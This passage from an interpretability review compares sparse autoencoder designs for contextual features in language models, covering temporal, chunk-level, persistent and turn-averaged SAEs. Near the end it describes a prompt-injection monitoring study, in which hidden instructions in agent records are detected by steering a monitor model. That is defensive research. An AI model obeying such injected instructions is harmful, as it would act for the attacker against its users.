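Many of the remaining latents respond to short phrases. Of the first 25 latents in the tokenized TopK SAE, Dooms and Wilhelm list only one, for movie storylines, as following an overall theme. Others respond to "shown that" and "found that", to units such as "feet" or "degrees" after a number, or to the second part of a split word. The table covers only single tokens, so the SAE still needs latents for common token pairs. The table also has the same entry for every "the", so it can't replace a latent for "the" in mathematical prose. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest extending the table to longer sequences.

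The encoder of a tokenized SAE still receives the full activation, including information about the current token. In earlier versions, the researchers also removed the token directions from the encoder, which made some latents harder to interpret. For example, a "Golden Gate Bridge" latent normally fires on "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge", each in the context of the words before it. Without the token directions, such latents tended not to fire on those words. A contextual latent may therefore need some token information for people to recognise what it represents.

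### Rewarding latents for staying steady

The Temporal SAE of Bhalla and colleagues has no separate place for the token. It assigns 20% of the latents to a high-level group and trains that group to follow context. The first part of the loss requires the group to reconstruct the activation as well as it can alone, and all the latents to reconstruct it together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t^{\text{high}} \rVert_2^2 + \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert_2^2$$

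This part comes from an earlier design, the Matryoshka SAE, which therefore serves as the main baseline. The new part is a contrastive loss. Each training batch contains $N$ pairs of adjacent positions, mostly from different texts. If $h_i$ is the high-level part of the code at the second position of pair $i$, $h_i'$ is the same part at the first position, and $s$ is cosine similarity, the loss is

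$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log\frac{e^{s(h_i,\,h_i')}}{\sum_j e^{s(h_i,\,h_j')}} \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\log\frac{e^{s(h_j,\,h_j')}}{\sum_i e^{s(h_i,\,h_j')}}$$

Each fraction works like the probability of picking a position's true neighbour from $N$ candidates. With four candidates, if the high-level latents never changed, all the similarities would be 1 and the probability would be 25%, the same as guessing. If each code were identical to its neighbour's and had nothing in common with the others, the probability would be $e/(e+3)$, or 48%. The loss therefore discourages both latents that are constant everywhere and those that change with every word. It suits properties such as topic and language, which are usually the same at adjacent positions and different in other texts.

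When Bhalla and colleagues dropped the comparison with other texts and simply penalised change between neighbouring tokens, probes using five latents became 7 percentage points less accurate at identifying the topic and 10 points less accurate at identifying the source passage.

These are the exam-question probes described earlier, where the topic is a question's subject and the source passage is the question itself. Temporal SAEs also did better on both topic and source for Wikipedia and general web pages, again with little or no decline on part of speech. The source result is partly a direct effect of training, because the contrastive loss trains the latents to tell one text from another. The topic result is more convincing because the loss does not reward similar codes for two different questions on the same subject.

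The two groups of latents don't separate context from token cleanly. Bhalla and colleagues call the other 80% of latents the syntactic group, but report in an appendix that part-of-speech information is spread equally over both groups. This makes sense, because the high-level group must also by itself reconstruct the activation, and the token accounts for much of it. The fact that a latent is in the high-level group is therefore weak evidence that it is contextual.

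As a safety case study, they searched a dataset of paired chatbot responses, with people's preferences marked, for latents that were more active on average in the rejected responses. Some had labels that fit the purpose of the dataset, such as "crime and malicious activities", while others, such as "legal and formal language" and "transition words and phrases", seemed irrelevant. The second kind tracked response length. Rejected responses averaged 49 tokens and preferred ones 38, partly because people often had to choose between a detailed harmful answer and a short, useless one.

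This is a real flaw in the dataset, and a Matryoshka SAE mostly pointed to irrelevant latents such as "specific bicycle components". However, a simple token count would also have found the flaw, and the Temporal SAE's top 15 latents still included ones labelled "the word the" and "phone numbers".

### Subtracting what the earlier text predicts

Lubana and colleagues divide each activation into a part that can be predicted from earlier positions and a part that is new. They call the method Temporal Feature Analysis. Both parts use the same decoder matrix $D$:

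$$\hat{x}_t = D\,z^{\text{pred}}(t) + D\,z^{\text{new}}(t), \qquad z^{\text{new}}(t) = \sigma\left(D^{\top}\left(x_t - D\,z^{\text{pred}}(t)\right)\right)$$

An attention layer computes the predictable code as a weighted average over earlier positions, using the current activation to choose the weights. $\sigma$ is the usual TopK or BatchTopK rule. The sparsity limit applies only to the new code, so the model's activation can carry the information that a text is in French from token to token without taking up one of the limited active latents each time.

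On web text, the method explained 79% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B's activations, the same as a BatchTopK SAE. The two parts also split the signal as intended. On the similarity index mentioned earlier, the predictable code scored 0.75 against the slowly changing half of the activations and 0.18 against the quickly changing half. The new code scored 0.19 against the slow half and 0.75 against the fast half.

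In 50 synthetic stories with marked events, the predictable codes of two tokens were much more similar when both came from the same event. Lubana and colleagues also compared garden-path sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is unexpectedly a verb, with clearer versions such as "The sailors man the boat". The similarity between the codes for subject and verb changed a lot between versions in standard SAEs but hardly at all in the predictable code. They take this as a sign that the predictable code represents the correct reading. But any code that changes slowly will be similar at neighbouring words, whatever the grammar, so this is weak evidence that the code captures grammar.

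A more informative test used an invented network of words. The researchers linked everyday words such as "apple" and "car" at random, took a long random walk along the links, and gave the model the list of words visited. The order of the list was the only clue to which words were linked. A plot of the predictable codes clearly showed the network's layout. When the researchers replaced the final position's code with the code for a different word, the model's predictions moved to that word's neighbours for four of the nine words. None of the other codes allowed this kind of edit.

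The predictable part makes up about three-quarters or more of the reconstruction's length, but on its own it explains only 11% to 17% of the variance, compared with 64% to 66% for the new part. Lubana and colleagues attribute this to the two signals changing at different speeds. Another possible reason is that the predictable part contains a vector that is almost the same at every position, which would add length but almost no variance. In that case, much of the predictable part would be unrelated to the particular text.

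The main drawback for labelling is that the predictable code is dense, with many entries active at once, so there is no short list of contextual latents to read and name. The new code can be labelled in the usual way, but it behaves much like a standard SAE. Training can also fail because the two parts compete to explain the same activation. In Llama models, the new part sometimes dominated until the researchers switched to BatchTopK, and in a late Llama layer the predictable part never became dominant. The attention layer is also large, adding about a billion parameters to an SAE with 16,384 latents by Luo and colleagues' estimate.

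### One code for a whole passage

The chunk-level SAEs of Wang and colleagues do not encode single positions at all. Their simplest version, Mean-Chunk, averages the activations over a chunk $A$ of 32 to 512 tokens and learns to reconstruct the average:

$$\mu_A = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A} x_t, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{mean}} = \lVert \mu_A - \hat{x}(\mu_A) \rVert_2^2$$

Averaging over a chunk shrinks the contribution of isolated words. If a word contributes 8 along its own direction at one position in a 128-token chunk, it contributes only 0.0625 to the average. A topic that contributes 1 at every position still contributes 1 to the average, so leaving it out would add 256 times as much squared error as leaving out the word.

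Averaging doesn't remove words that recur throughout the chunk, or its general style. Cross-Chunk goes further by predicting the average of the neighbouring chunk $B$ from the same document, in both directions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \mu_B - \hat{x}(\mu_A) \rVert_2^2 + \lVert \mu_A - \hat{x}(\mu_B) \rVert_2^2\right)$$

The language model processes the chunks separately, so attention can't pass information between them. A subject shared by both chunks helps predict $B$, but wording that occurs only in $A$ does not. A third version, Joint-Chunk, reconstructs $A$ with all its latents and predicts $B$ with half of them.

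In the count described in the first section, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk latents were high-level, compared with 17.2% for a BatchTopK SAE. The figure for a Temporal SAE trained on the same text was 16.8%, so rewarding steadiness did not make high-level latents more common.

In the retrieval test, an autoencoder is used to find which of 749 chunks comes from the same document as a query chunk. All the candidates are the same length, and the right one shares few words with the query. Cross-Chunk ranked it among the top five in 77.0% of cases, compared with 64.1% for the Temporal SAE. But Cross-Chunk was trained on almost the same task, since information that predicts a neighbouring passage also identifies it. On a task less like its training, classifying recent scientific papers by field from the ten most similar earlier papers, Cross-Chunk was right 77.4% of the time and the BatchTopK SAE 74.5%.

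Wang and colleagues chose one latent per SAE for each of five reasoning patterns, including backtracking. They set each latent's threshold so that no more than 5% of ordinary documents exceeded it. A language model rewrote 100 new backtracking passages without cue words such as "wait". Mean-Chunk detected 66% of the rewritten passages, while the BatchTopK and Temporal SAEs each detected fewer than 5%, about what we would expect from false alarms.

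This is a large difference, but the test was deliberately hard for the two token-level SAEs. The rewriting removed the words that had triggered their latents, and a second set of passages, with cues but no reasoning, had to include those words. Wang and colleagues reply that passages worth finding often lack such words, which fairly defends the test as a measure of practical use. In the original passages, the Temporal SAE detected more reasoning than any other design.

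They also score each SAE by averaging two rates over all five patterns: the share of cue-free reasoning that it detects and the share of cue-only passages that it correctly ignores. A detector that never fires would score 50%. BatchTopK scored 46.6% and Temporal 25.9%, while three variants of Joint-Chunk scored between 59% and 64%. So the advantage of chunk-level training holds beyond backtracking, but these variants are only moderately better than a detector that never fires.

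### Whether the model uses what these latents follow

An SAE trained to keep its latents steady across tokens will have steady latents, and one trained on averaged activations will have latents that describe whole passages. Because the training method produces these latents, finding them doesn't show that the language model itself uses the properties they track. The information might not be present at any single position, or it might be present without affecting what later layers do.

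The design of the Temporal SAE partly resolves the first doubt. It encodes each position separately, so a latent can stay active through a French passage only if every activation in the passage contains something that keeps it active. Training can favour some of the information in the activations, but it can't add any. It is less clear whether training favours information that the model retains for long. Luo and colleagues trained their own Temporal SAEs and found that the model's activations did not clearly persist longer along the directions of high-level latents than along those of the other latents. In Pythia-160M, the high-level latents were less smooth than the rest, the opposite of what Bhalla and colleagues had reported.

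Averaging over a chunk does not guarantee this. The words "reef", "coral" and "tide" each have their own direction, and a latent that adds up those directions would follow marine biology even if no single activation represented the subject. A useful control would be to train the same SAE on averaged token embeddings, before attention has added any context, and count the high-level latents. The backtracking test partly addresses this concern. The cue-only passages had the same topic and setting as the originals, but Mean-Chunk largely did not respond to them, which a simple tally of topic words would not explain.

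A design from Luo and colleagues avoids rewarding steadiness in the first place. In their Persistent SAE, each latent $j$ has a memory $h_j$ that fades at its own rate, and the decoder reconstructs the activation from these memories:

$$h_j(t) = \lambda_j\,h_j(t-1) + (1-\lambda_j)\,z_j(t)$$

Training sets $\lambda_j$, a number between 0 and 1, only to improve the reconstruction. If remembering a latent doesn't help reconstruct later positions, its $\lambda_j$ should become small. Most latents ended up with short memories and a few with long ones. The model's own activations also persisted longer along the directions of latents with a larger $\lambda_j$, which was not true of the Temporal SAEs. Probes on the slowest latents identified the current subject almost as well as probes on latents chosen using subject labels. These results are the best evidence that contextual latents reflect something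 in the activations, because the training objective did not explicitly favor them.

The evidence that the model uses this information is weaker. Steering with Temporal SAE latents changed the subject of the output and harmed its coherence less than steering with other latents did. Mean-Chunk had the highest steering score among the designs that Wang and colleagues compared. These results show that intervening on a direction can change the output, but they don't show that the model normally relies on that direction.

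Luo and colleagues studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads. They gave Gemma-2-2B records of agents at work and asked it whether an injection had occurred. Pushing the model's activations along a direction built from slow latents changed its yes-or-no answer more, and more consistently, than pushing them along directions from standard SAEs, including when the question came hundreds of tokens after the attack. They note that this result concerns the judgement of a separate monitoring model and doesn't show any effect on the agents' own actions.

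In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) averaged activations over whole turns of a conversation. They used gradients to estimate how strongly latents in one layer influence latents in later layers. To test an estimate, they pushed the activations along the earlier latent's decoder vector and measured the change in the later latent. Across 300 conversations, the estimates almost always predicted whether the later latent would go up or down, so later layers do respond to these directions. The estimates predicted the size of the effects less accurately than they did for per-token latents, and the test covered only the strongest estimated links.

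All these interventions add something to the activations or replace part of them. A more direct test would be to delete a contextual latent's contribution throughout a passage where it fires naturally and see whether the model gets worse at predicting that passage.

### Losing the location

A chunk-level latent for backtracking can show that a change of plan occurs somewhere in 128 tokens, but not where. Running the SAE on single positions doesn't solve this. When Der and colleagues applied their turn-averaged SAE to individual tokens, the squared error was 1.8 times the squared length of the activations, which is worse than the ratio of 1 that an SAE would get by always returning zero.

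They also found that per-token latents better capture the details that make a text unique, while turn-averaged latents better describe it as a whole. Given the labels of a turn's strongest latents, a language model picked the right text from ten candidates 95.0% of the time with per-token latents and 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged ones. But when it judged which list of labels described the turn more completely, it preferred the turn-averaged list in 79.7% of direct comparisons.

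Some of the location can be recovered with a little algebra. Before the sparsity rule applies, a latent's value on a chunk is the average of the values that its encoder weights give at each position:

$$w_i \cdot \mu_A + b_i = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A}\left(w_i \cdot x_t + b_i\right)$$

A researcher can therefore rank the positions by how much they contribute, but should check the ranking against the text. Training constrained only the average, so a single position may contribute for reasons unrelated to the latent's label.

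Designs that keep one code per position lose less information, but they blur the boundaries. In a Persistent SAE, a latent with $\lambda_j = 0.99$ that fires once at a strength of 8 raises its memory by 0.08, and half of that remains 69 tokens later. The memory indicates that the latent fired recently, but the exact position has to be read from the original activation $z_j(t)$. These activations are harder to interpret for slow latents, which fire relatively often on punctuation and conjunctions. In Gemma-2-2B, automatic explanations of slow latents scored 0.79, compared with 0.89 for fast latents.

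A single SAE can also contain both kinds of latent. Der and colleagues trained a nested SAE in which half of the latents reconstruct the average of a turn and the full set reconstructs each token. Its error on single tokens was 0.167, close to the 0.162 of a per-token SAE. Its error on turn averages was 0.116, compared with 0.097 for the purely turn-averaged SAE. But its labels described a turn less completely than those of either of the other two SAEs.

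Monitoring may work best with both fast and slow latents. In Luo and colleagues' prompt-injection experiment, fast latents and standard SAEs gave the clearest signal at the end of the untrusted text. Their accuracy fell towards chance as the conversation continued, while the slow latents still carried a usable signal.
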